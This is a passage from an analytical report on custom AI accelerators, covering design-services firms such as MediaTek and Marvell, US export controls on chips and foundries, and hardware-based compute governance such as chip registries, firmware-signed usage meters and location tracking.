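MediaTek is the most ambitious of them. It already has the work on the inference version of Google's eighth-generation TPU, and in the summer of 2026 it raised its target for 2027 from 10–15 per cent of the custom-accelerator market to 15–20 per cent. *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* (Liu, 2026) credits the breadth of its design services. The Taipei Times (2026) puts the market at $80 billion, which makes the target worth $12 billion to $16 billion. Financial analysts expect slightly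 more. *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) gives a consensus forecast of NT$535 billion (about $17 billion) for 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion for 2028.

These forecasts deserve some doubt. TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Doubles 2026 AI ASIC Revenue Target to $2B* (2026) reports that MediaTek expected about $2 billion from AI chips for all of 2026, perhaps a fifth of what Broadcom earns from custom accelerators in one quarter. MediaTek planned to begin volume production of its first accelerator for an American cloud company only in the last quarter of 2026, and a second will not follow until 2028. To reach the consensus figure, its AI revenue would have to grow more than sevenfold in a year, mostly from one product for one customer. In November, DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) described MediaTek as trying to become an exclusive supplier,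 which would replace Google's old dependence with a new one.

Marvell's terms with Google suggest that Google has more bargaining power. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) discloses a July agreement covering inference accelerators and several kinds of chip that work alongside the TPU, such as storage and network controllers. Marvell also gave Google a warrant to buy up to 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Google earns most of the warrant in 240 steps, one for every $500 million it spends, for a total of $120 billion according to Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026).

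Each step covers about 240,000 shares. If Marvell's share price were $300, each step would be worth about $22 million to Google, equivalent to a 4.5 per cent rebate on the chips it had bought. A company that controlled a chokepoint would have little need to pay customers to stay.

Amazon, whose in-house team leads the work on Trainium, shows how far a buyer can go without Broadcom. Marvell and Alchip have only supporting roles there. Counterpoint Research predicted in January 2026, before Google's deal with Marvell, that competition from Alchip and others would cut Marvell's share of design services to 8 per cent in 2027. It expected Broadcom to have 60 per cent. If MediaTek reached 20 per cent as well, the index for design services would be at least 4,060, close to the figure for HBM. (The three shares come from different sources and may not measure quite the same thing.)

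A design-services firm would still be easier to replace than an HBM maker. A buyer can do it in one chip generation by hiring a competitor or more engineers, as Google, Amazon and others have done. Replacing an HBM maker means qualifying another company's memory when all three makers have sold everything they can make.

Broadcom has the most power over a customer in the middle of a project. A customer whose partner quit after two years of work would probably miss a generation of chips. Google's first chip with MediaTek came about a year late even though everyone involved was trying to finish it. A government that barred Broadcom from serving a particular company could therefore delay that company's chips by a year or two, but not stop them permanently.

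Marvell sold two million convertible preferred shares to Nvidia in March 2026 (Marvell, 2026), so the company that custom chips threaten most now has a financial interest in a firm that helps to design them. A cloud company choosing a partner to help design a rival to Nvidia's chips has some reason to ask whether Nvidia has any say over which projects Marvell takes on, though the stake does not show that it does.

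The shift towards MediaTek and Alchip also moves some design work from American firms to Taiwanese ones. The US government has direct authority over Broadcom and Marvell. It can still regulate MediaTek indirectly, through the American design software MediaTek uses and through TSMC, as US export rules already do with foreign chip designers.

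## How do export rules reach a chip that its designer never sells?

American export rules apply when a controlled product crosses a border, whether or not anybody pays for it. When Google moves its own TPUs from a packaging plant in Taiwan to its data centre in Singapore, the law treats the shipment as an export. Custom accelerators were therefore never exempt, but it is harder to tell which of them the rules cover. Nvidia knows how fast its chips are and applies for its own licences, while a foundry working from a customer's design may have only the customer's word for how fast the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has responded by making the foundries check.

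### Which chips need a licence

The bureau's control list has an entry for AI accelerators, numbered 3A090, and sorts chips into it by speed. It gives each chip a score for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 16,000. It does half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same score.

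A chip belongs in the strictest class, 3A090.a, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density (its score divided by its die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers slower chips made by dividing up a fast one. A quarter of an H100 would score only 4,000, but it would have the whole chip's density of about 20.

The rules exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if they score below 4,800, which covers most phone and laptop chips. A driving chip can still reach that threshold. NIO quotes 1,000 TOPS for its NX9031, which would give the chip a score of 8,000 if those are 8-bit operations.

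The thresholds apply regardless of who designed a chip or whether it is for sale. Amazon's Trainium2 scores about 10,700 and Google's TPUv7 about 36,800, so both need a licence wherever an H100 would. The government can also restrict chips that score below the thresholds, as it did in 2025 with Nvidia's H20, which fell just short of them. One recent relaxation favours chips sold on the open market. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents case by case, but the Federal Register notice limits this to chips that are commercially available in the United States. Microsoft's Maia, which nobody else can buy, would apparently not qualify.

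### American law in a Taiwanese factory

The United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan or South Korea through its foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if the chip, or a major part of the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), nobody can make advanced chips without American technology, software and tools, so in practice the rule covers every advanced foundry outside China. If a designer in Zurich ordered a chip from TSMC for a customer in Shanghai, the shipment would need an American licence even though none of the three companies is American. TSMC has good reason to comply because it depends on American machines and the companies that service them.

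In January 2025 the bureau extended the rule to chips going anywhere in the world, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope, though a chip that falls under American law needs a licence only for some destinations and some recipients.

Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs one just as its parent does. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

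### The dies that reached Huawei

Export rules on foundries don't work if the foundry does not know whose chips it is making. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI accelerators, has been on the US government's Entity List of restricted companies since 2019, and the foreign direct product rule has barred TSMC from making its designs since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die made by TSMC.

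TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo had links to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, and denied ever doing business with Huawei. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Sastry paper, later estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. At 320 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, each die would score about 5,000 to 6,400. Three million would add up to roughly a million H100-equivalents, though Huawei probably did not turn every die into a working accelerator. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of more than $1 billion.

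If the die had been described honestly, it would have fallen under 3A090.a, and TSMC would have needed a licence to supply it to any Chinese customer. Under the guidance then in force, a warning sign for foundries was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But a foundry that hands over bare dies never sees the HBM, because a packaging company adds it later.

The bureau found several other reasons why foundries could not verify what customers told them. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are fast enough to need a licence. A customer can also order a die just under that limit and have a packaging company combine several in one product. Contracts may forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. The bureau also described persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries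 and shell companies. In January 2025 it added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and published a new rule for foundries.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. Because a foundry cannot tell how fast a chip will be, the rule instead uses the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished product, both of which the foundry can determine.

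Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a data-centre accelerator in class 3A090.a. They therefore cannot use the usual exemption for phone and car chips. The presumption binds only these companies, and once a chip reaches its designer, the designer classifies it by its actual speed.

The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways. The first is to rely on a designer that the US government trusts. The first version of the bureau's list of approved designers included Nvidia and AMD but also Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, along with the design-services firms Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Smaller companies can be authorised without being on the list. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another country under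 a US arms embargo, and agree to give the foundry information about their orders.

Alternatively, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Finally, an approved packaging company can attest to the same thing. There are 24 such companies, six of them South Korean.

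Foundries send the government the information they get from authorised designers in quarterly reports, which began on 31 May, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The reports exclude orders from approved designers. The government therefore gets regular information about a small start-up in Taiwan or Germany, but the reports don't show how many TPUs Google orders.

The transistor limit works less well when designers use transistors more efficiently. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and scores 16,000, or 200 per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip with just under 30 billion would score almost 6,000, well over the 4,800 threshold. A dishonest designer with a good accelerator could have stayed under the transistor limit and still had a chip that needed a licence. The November 2026 rule deals with this by no longer accepting transistor counts from the riskiest customers.

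### What changed on 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect the day it was published. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a never-enforced worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration.

The rule leaves some designers with only one way past the presumption. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade-press article, these are companies located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia to order chips under the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

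| Way past the presumption | Who vouches | Who can use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | Approved or authorised designer | Approved designers from any country, and authorised ones from Taiwan and mostly allied countries |
| Foundry packages the chip | Foundry, for the transistor count | Designers outside the countries named above |
| Approved packaging company | Packager, for the transistor count | Designers outside the countries named above |

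*美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) collects reports that Samsung and TSMC immediately told Chinese customers that some deliveries would stop until the US government granted licences. Samsung's affected customers include Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The number of chips the foundries held back is unknown. The pause also affected phone chips, which foundries previously cleared by showing that they were not for AI. An industry source expected the government to license the phone chips but warned that the delay alone could disrupt production. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back orders from some non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied with the rules.

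Accelerators now also need a licence to enter Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

The rule's other new control concerns renting chips remotely, which American export rules did not restrict until this year. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. The bureau has not fully withdrawn that opinion, but it now requires a licence to send accelerators to a data centre if the sender knows that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose parents are in China,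 Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP. That is a small number of modern chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,700 | 1,120 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16,000 | 750 |
| Google TPUv7 | 36,800 | 330 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

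President Biden's 2023 order required reports on clusters more than 130 times as large as the new control's threshold. The new control counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot split a customer's chips between two sites to stay below the threshold. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see.

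Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia. Buying enough Blackwells to reach the threshold would cost only about $11 million, so the contract was probably far above it.

### The dates that now apply

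Under the original foundry rule, all designers from Taiwan and the allied groups counted as authorised until 13 April 2026. After that, only those that had applied for approval would keep the status, for only 180 days. Shortly before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. The agency expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

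| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Designers that have not applied for approval lose authorised status |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the November rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already gave Chinese-owned companies significant compute need a licence to go on |
| 29 June 2027 | Authorised status ends for a designer that applied on 31 December |

The 180 days run from the application, so applying early doesn't help a designer unless the bureau decides quickly. A designer that applied in May 2026 would lose its authorised status on 31 December if the bureau had not decided by then. The February date is also less clear than it looks. Under the rule, data centres that miss it risk "future export restrictions", and Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals contestable.

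### An American cloud company in Malaysia

Suppose Google wants to put 10,000 TPUv7s in a data centre in Malaysia. The TPUv7 is a data-centre accelerator that scores 36,800, so it falls under 3A090.a. TSMC must presume this classification anyway, but it can release the chips because Google and Broadcom, which designed them, are approved companies. Malaysia is one of the five countries to which exports now require a licence, but Google is exempt because its parent company is American. The exporter only has to report the shipment.

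Google still has to watch whom it serves. The control on remote access applies if the site lets companies with Chinese parents use more than about 330 of its 10,000 chips for work other than product recommendation. Google would then need a licence to ship the chips if it knew of these customers beforehand, or a licence for the change of use if they came later.

A Malaysian cloud company would need a licence to buy the same chips from Google for the same building. So would a Malaysian bank that wanted TPUs for its own data centre, even if it never rented them out. In these five countries, the rule makes it easier for American hyperscalers to rent out chips they own than to sell them, just as Google and Amazon are starting to sell. It also gives the hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors.

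Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Two weeks earlier, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for better guidance and support for companies that now need licences. The rule mentions possible US responses to countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system.

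### A new designer at TSMC

Suppose two start-ups, one in Munich and one in Singapore, each order a 5-nanometre networking chip with 15 billion transistors from TSMC. Neither start-up is on the approved list.

The Munich company can get its chips in several ways. It can be an authorised designer if it applies by the end of December and agrees to the reporting. Without that status, TSMC can package the chip itself and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Even if TSMC did neither, it could deliver the chips to Germany without a licence, because the November rule withdrew the worldwide licence requirement. The presumption would matter if, for instance, TSMC shipped the chips directly to a customer in Thailand.

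The Singaporean company can no longer use transistor counts, and Singapore is in neither of the allied groups that authorised designers come from. TSMC must therefore treat the networking chip as an AI accelerator and obtain a licence to deliver it to Singapore, unless the bureau adds the company to its approved list. The Munich company, meanwhile, could order an actual accelerator faster than an H100 and receive it in Germany without a licence.

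The Singaporean company might try hiring MediaTek, an approved designer, to finish the design. TSMC would then have to decide whether to treat the chip as MediaTek's or the Singaporean company's. If a design-services firm's approval covered all its customers' chips, a front company could avoid the presumption by hiring an approved firm, so the bureau is unlikely to accept that approval without checks on the customer. The same issue applies to custom accelerators in general, since most newcomers rely on a design-services firm.

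Chinese designers have the fewest options. Chinese carmakers, whose 4- and 5-nanometre driving chips fall well within the presumption, are among the most exposed. Faisal reports that the new rules cover car chips as well as phone chips. If these companies cannot get licences, they will have to turn to Chinese foundries, which American law does not reach in the same way.

### Industry's objections

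In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, objected to the foundry rule. It accepted that export controls are necessary but argued that the rule caught too many harmless chips.

The association's main request was an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. The exemption would spare foundries a great deal of paperwork. But a 10-billion-transistor chip as efficient as an H100 would have a total processing performance of 2,000 and a performance density of about 20, which is enough for class 3A090.a. A company could also join several such chips. The association partly acknowledged these problems by offering to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or fast links between dies. That narrower exemption seems reasonable, because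 training a large model on small chips with neither would be very slow.

The association also wanted to exempt prototypes. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost of a trial run, and each customer gets a few hundred dies. The association suggested a limit of 600 dies or ten wafers per customer in each run. If every die had almost 30 billion transistors and matched an H100's performance per transistor, 600 of them would amount to about 225 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the November rule's threshold for a significant amount. The risk would come from a customer placing many such orders, which a yearly limit could address.

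Another complaint was that a foundry needs an approved packager's attestation before it can ship the wafers, when the packager has no finished product to inspect and can only vouch for the plan. This looks like a real flaw. It adds work and also weakens the safeguard, because the plan comes from the customer, whom the rule requires the foundry to doubt. A foundry that packages chips itself, as TSMC can, avoids the problem.

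The association made two further requests that were harder to grant. It asked the bureau not to count dummy transistors, which do no computing and only keep the surface of the chip even during manufacture. The foundry could identify them only by studying the design file or trusting the customer. The association also asked that approval of an American company extend to its wholly owned subsidiaries anywhere. There is some logic in this, since restrictions on a Chinese parent already extend to its subsidiaries. The same reasoning appears in the November rule, but only for shipments to American-owned companies in the five new countries.

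The association's broadest worry was that foreign customers would avoid American suppliers. That is a serious threat to companies that sell finished chips or design software, but a weaker objection to the foundry rule, because a customer who leaves Nvidia for a Swiss or Korean designer still needs a foundry, and the rule applies to the foundry.

### What foundries can and cannot check

The factory is the best place for an outsider to check an accelerator that nobody sells. TSMC makes nearly all of the hyperscalers' chips and many of the Chinese ones, so a rule that binds TSMC covers designers who have never dealt with an American export official. If more companies design chips, TSMC has more customers to check, but none of them can avoid the check. The Sophgo order would now need a licence whatever Sophgo said about the chip.

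Foundries check the biggest custom programmes least closely, because approved designers still classify their own chips. That is a sensible use of limited effort if the aim is to keep chips away from China, since Google has little reason to lie to TSMC about a TPU. It would be a poor way to count each American company's compute.

The bureau must also be willing to punish foundries that check their customers poorly. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks. TSMC's quick reaction in November 2026 suggests that it takes the risk of a penalty seriously.

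A foundry doesn't have the sales records a merchant seller has, and it can't follow a chip after it leaves the packaging plant. TSMC delivers a custom chip to its designer or to a server maker and has no way of knowing whether a company in Shenzhen is using it over the internet a year later. The bureau now expects data-centre operators to find out who owns their customers, and for Google's or Amazon's own chips, the operator is also the designer.

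## What does a regulator lose when a chip's designer also owns it?

When Nvidia sells accelerators to a cloud company, two firms with different interests record the sale, and a regulator can compare their accounts. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, Google alone records where the chip is, who uses it and what it computes. A regulator would have to ask Google itself for much of the information that Nvidia could provide about its own customers.

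### What a sale reveals

Outsiders can learn a lot about who owns the world's AI chips from sales, as Epoch AI's ownership estimates show. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta for 9.3 per cent. It then checks whether each company's capital spending looks large enough to have paid for the chips.

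The check works fairly well for Microsoft and Meta, which relied mainly on Nvidia, but badly for Google. Google's capital spending in 2025 was about $90 billion, $18 billion more than Meta's, but Epoch AI estimates that TPUs and their data centres cost Google well over $18 billion. Google could therefore have bought fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, and its accounts don't show how many fewer. A regulator with legal powers could demand Google's internal records, but it would have no buyer's or seller's records to check most of them against.

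Nvidia's records also have gaps, because it often sells through server makers and distributors, and its invoices may not name the final owner. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Chips that a cloud company keeps for itself are harder to divert because they never reach a distributor. For export controls, a TPU in Google's own building is probably less of a worry than a GPU that has passed through several resellers.

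While its chips are scarce, Nvidia can also demand information from its customers that a government might want. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information about neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's GPUs. Before Nvidia allocates them any chips, they must now list their customers and say how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. It wants the customer information for commercial reasons, but a regulator could ask to see it. Google allocates its own TPUs, so no chip seller can make the same demand of its cloud business.

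### A registry without sales

A chip registry can work without sales records if the factories report what they make. Suppose TSMC reports packaging a million TPUs in a year, and Google declares 950,000 in named data centres, 25,000 in warehouses and 15,000 that failed in testing. The remaining 10,000 need an explanation. If they were TPUv7s, they would be equivalent to 23,000 H100s, about 30 times the amount of compute that the November 2026 rule counts as significant.

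A regulator could compare the number of chips TSMC makes for Google with the number Google declares, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This would catch missing chips because TSMC has no obvious reason to help Google hide them. It cannot confirm that the declared chips are where Google says they are, so inspectors would still have to visit a sample of sites. The US government would also have to change what foundries report, since their quarterly reports leave out orders from approved designers such as Google.

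*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres, so few companies would have to report. The difficult part is giving each chip an identity that nobody can copy. One candidate is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between dies, but its security needs more research.

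Customs data can help in the meantime, because it also covers shipments that involve no sale. Researchers have used trade statistics to find countries through which companies evade export controls. However, the statistics group accelerators with many other chips, and they don't cover chips that a company packages and installs in the same country.

### How a safeguard inside the chip works

An H100 runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature, which the chip checks each time it starts. Nvidia builds secret keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip can also send a signed statement of which firmware it is running. Cloud companies use these features to protect customers who share hardware, but they could also support three kinds of on-chip mechanism.

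Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. According to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the several dozen servers needed to time the chips' replies would cost under $1 million over several years. The check can run as software on chips like the H100.

Usage meters count the operations a chip performs and subtract them from an allowance. The H100 already counts its arithmetic, memory traffic and power use, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and an owner may be able to access them through the firmware. A more secure proposal spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own meter and fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of an H100. Nobody has built a working version. By one estimate, the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop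 such a mechanism, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

Licensing adds a regulator's approval to the meter. The chip generates a random number, the regulator signs a licence that includes it, and the chip verifies the signature with a key stored in its circuits. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. In one proposal, a GPU whose licence expired would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel has already sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which locks some processor features until the customer pays for them.

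*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The last two columns of the table compare whose cooperation a regulator would need for a GPU in a neocloud and for a TPU that Google keeps.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Nvidia GPU in a neocloud | TPU that Google keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Deployable now | Neocloud | Google |
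| Data-centre inspections | Deployable now | Neocloud | Google |
| Customer checks | Near-term | Neocloud | Google |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Factories, Nvidia, neocloud | Factories, Google |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Nvidia, neocloud | Google |
| Tamper-resistant location checks | Needs research | Nvidia | Google |
| Usage meters | Needs research | Nvidia | Google |
| Remote shutdown | Needs research, and politically speculative | Nvidia | Google |

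The ratings date from April 2026. Nvidia already runs a simple form of location check, so the near-term rating for software now looks cautious, at least for Nvidia's chips. It is harder to tell whether a check would still work if the owner tried to defeat it.

### Who signs the firmware

Nvidia can put a location check or a meter on several generations of GPUs by writing one piece of firmware and requiring customers to install it. Customers cannot quietly alter the firmware, because only Nvidia can sign a new version. A regulator has reason to trust the meter because the company that signs the firmware is separate from the company that uses the chip.

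Google decides which firmware its TPUs will accept, so it could sign firmware that makes a meter under-report without having to bypass any security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides potential attackers into three groups by capability. Commercial firms mostly look for weak points in software, and signed firmware should stop them. Well-resourced criminal groups can also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. States can also plant a back door while a chip is being designed or made. A company that designs its own accelerators has a commercial firm's motives but the access that the paper attributes only to states.

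Google would be taking a large risk if it rigged the meter on its own chip, since many engineers would probably have to know. But a regulator needs positive evidence that the meter is accurate, and for an in-house chip almost all of that evidence would come from the company that built it. Outsiders cannot buy some of these chips to examine them. TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator by taking one apart, but it would have no obvious way to get a Microsoft Maia.

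Some engineering remedies exist. A chip could accept firmware only if both the designer and an independent laboratory had signed it. The secure part of the chip could use a design that anyone can inspect, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Or another company could supply the separate monitoring processor that Scher and Thiergart describe. If ten companies each released a new accelerator every two years, a laboratory would have to assess five designs a year and check every firmware update.

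Nvidia also has a conflict of interest as a supervisor. Trackers might put off some of its customers, and it has lobbied against export bills. Republican Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to defeat one of his earlier measures. A company that uses its own chips has no chip sales to lose, and it can update all its chips without persuading a customer. If the law required Google to install a meter approved by an outside laboratory, Google could probably do it faster than Nvidia could.

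### Nvidia's tracker and the bills in Congress

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would tighten its oversight of how customers deploy and use its technology, and require neoclouds outside the United States to run the software. The tool is free, and Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

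EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's location-tracking system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines server data with signal delays. By Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so the system covers less than 2 per cent of them. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

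Congress is considering making checks like these compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. Under the strictest option, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

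The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Both accounts could be accurate, because Nvidia's recent GPUs have the security hardware that a location check needs, while a smaller designer may have to add it.

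The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country," according to the clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Because the clause refers to movement and not sale, it would seem to cover a TPU that Google sends to its own data centre in Singapore. It would not cover a TPU in Iowa, so the government would learn nothing from it about the compute that American companies hold at home.

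Inspection is probably the best of the three options for in-house chips, because an inspector can count TPUs as easily as GPUs. A company's statement about chips it designed, owns and operates gives a regulator little independent evidence, and the chips' location signals depend on the company's own firmware. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, points out a weakness in the text, which allows "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. An owner that knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This would be hard for a cloud company to do unnoticed with tens of thousands of installed accelerators, but not for a smuggler with a few racks.

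The bill was close to passing at the start of December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that he gave it on 3 December. Scott had not signalled his support before then, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

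Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign them as part of a defence bill because he wants its military spending.

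### Five companies with most of the chips

One argument for relying on cloud companies is that there are few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner, and it omits the chips Microsoft and Meta design themselves. Including those chips would raise the five companies' share slightly.

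Custom accelerators are one reason the share is so high. The five companies accounted for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, whereas Epoch AI counts every TPU and Trainium as belonging to Google or Amazon. A hyperscaler that designs its own chips therefore makes ownership more concentrated, as long as it keeps them. Google's sales of TPUs to outsiders will make ownership less concentrated, and Epoch AI plans to revise its method to allow for them.

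As with HBM, ownership is more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, which leaves roughly 36 per cent for the other three. If those three were equal in size, the five companies' contribution to the HHI would be:

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157

An index at that level would be equivalent to about nine equal-sized owners, so ownership is much less concentrated than memory or packaging. But all five companies are American, and their combined share alone gives an index of about 5,000 when calculated by country. The US government could question the owners of most of the world's AI compute by writing to five companies. Other governments have less power over these owners. Malaysia can inspect a Google data centre on its territory, but the people who can change the firmware are subject first to American law.

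### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Cloud companies already collect much of what a regulator would want, because they need it for billing. Their systems record which accelerators a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from these signals without seeing the customer's code, and it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

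Customer checks would also identify the customer. As in banking, the cloud company would verify who owns and runs the business and why it wants the compute. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, asked American providers to verify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives operators a new reason to check whether a customer has a Chinese parent. None of this depends on who designed the chips, so a cloud company can check a customer who rents Trainium as easily as one who rents an H100.

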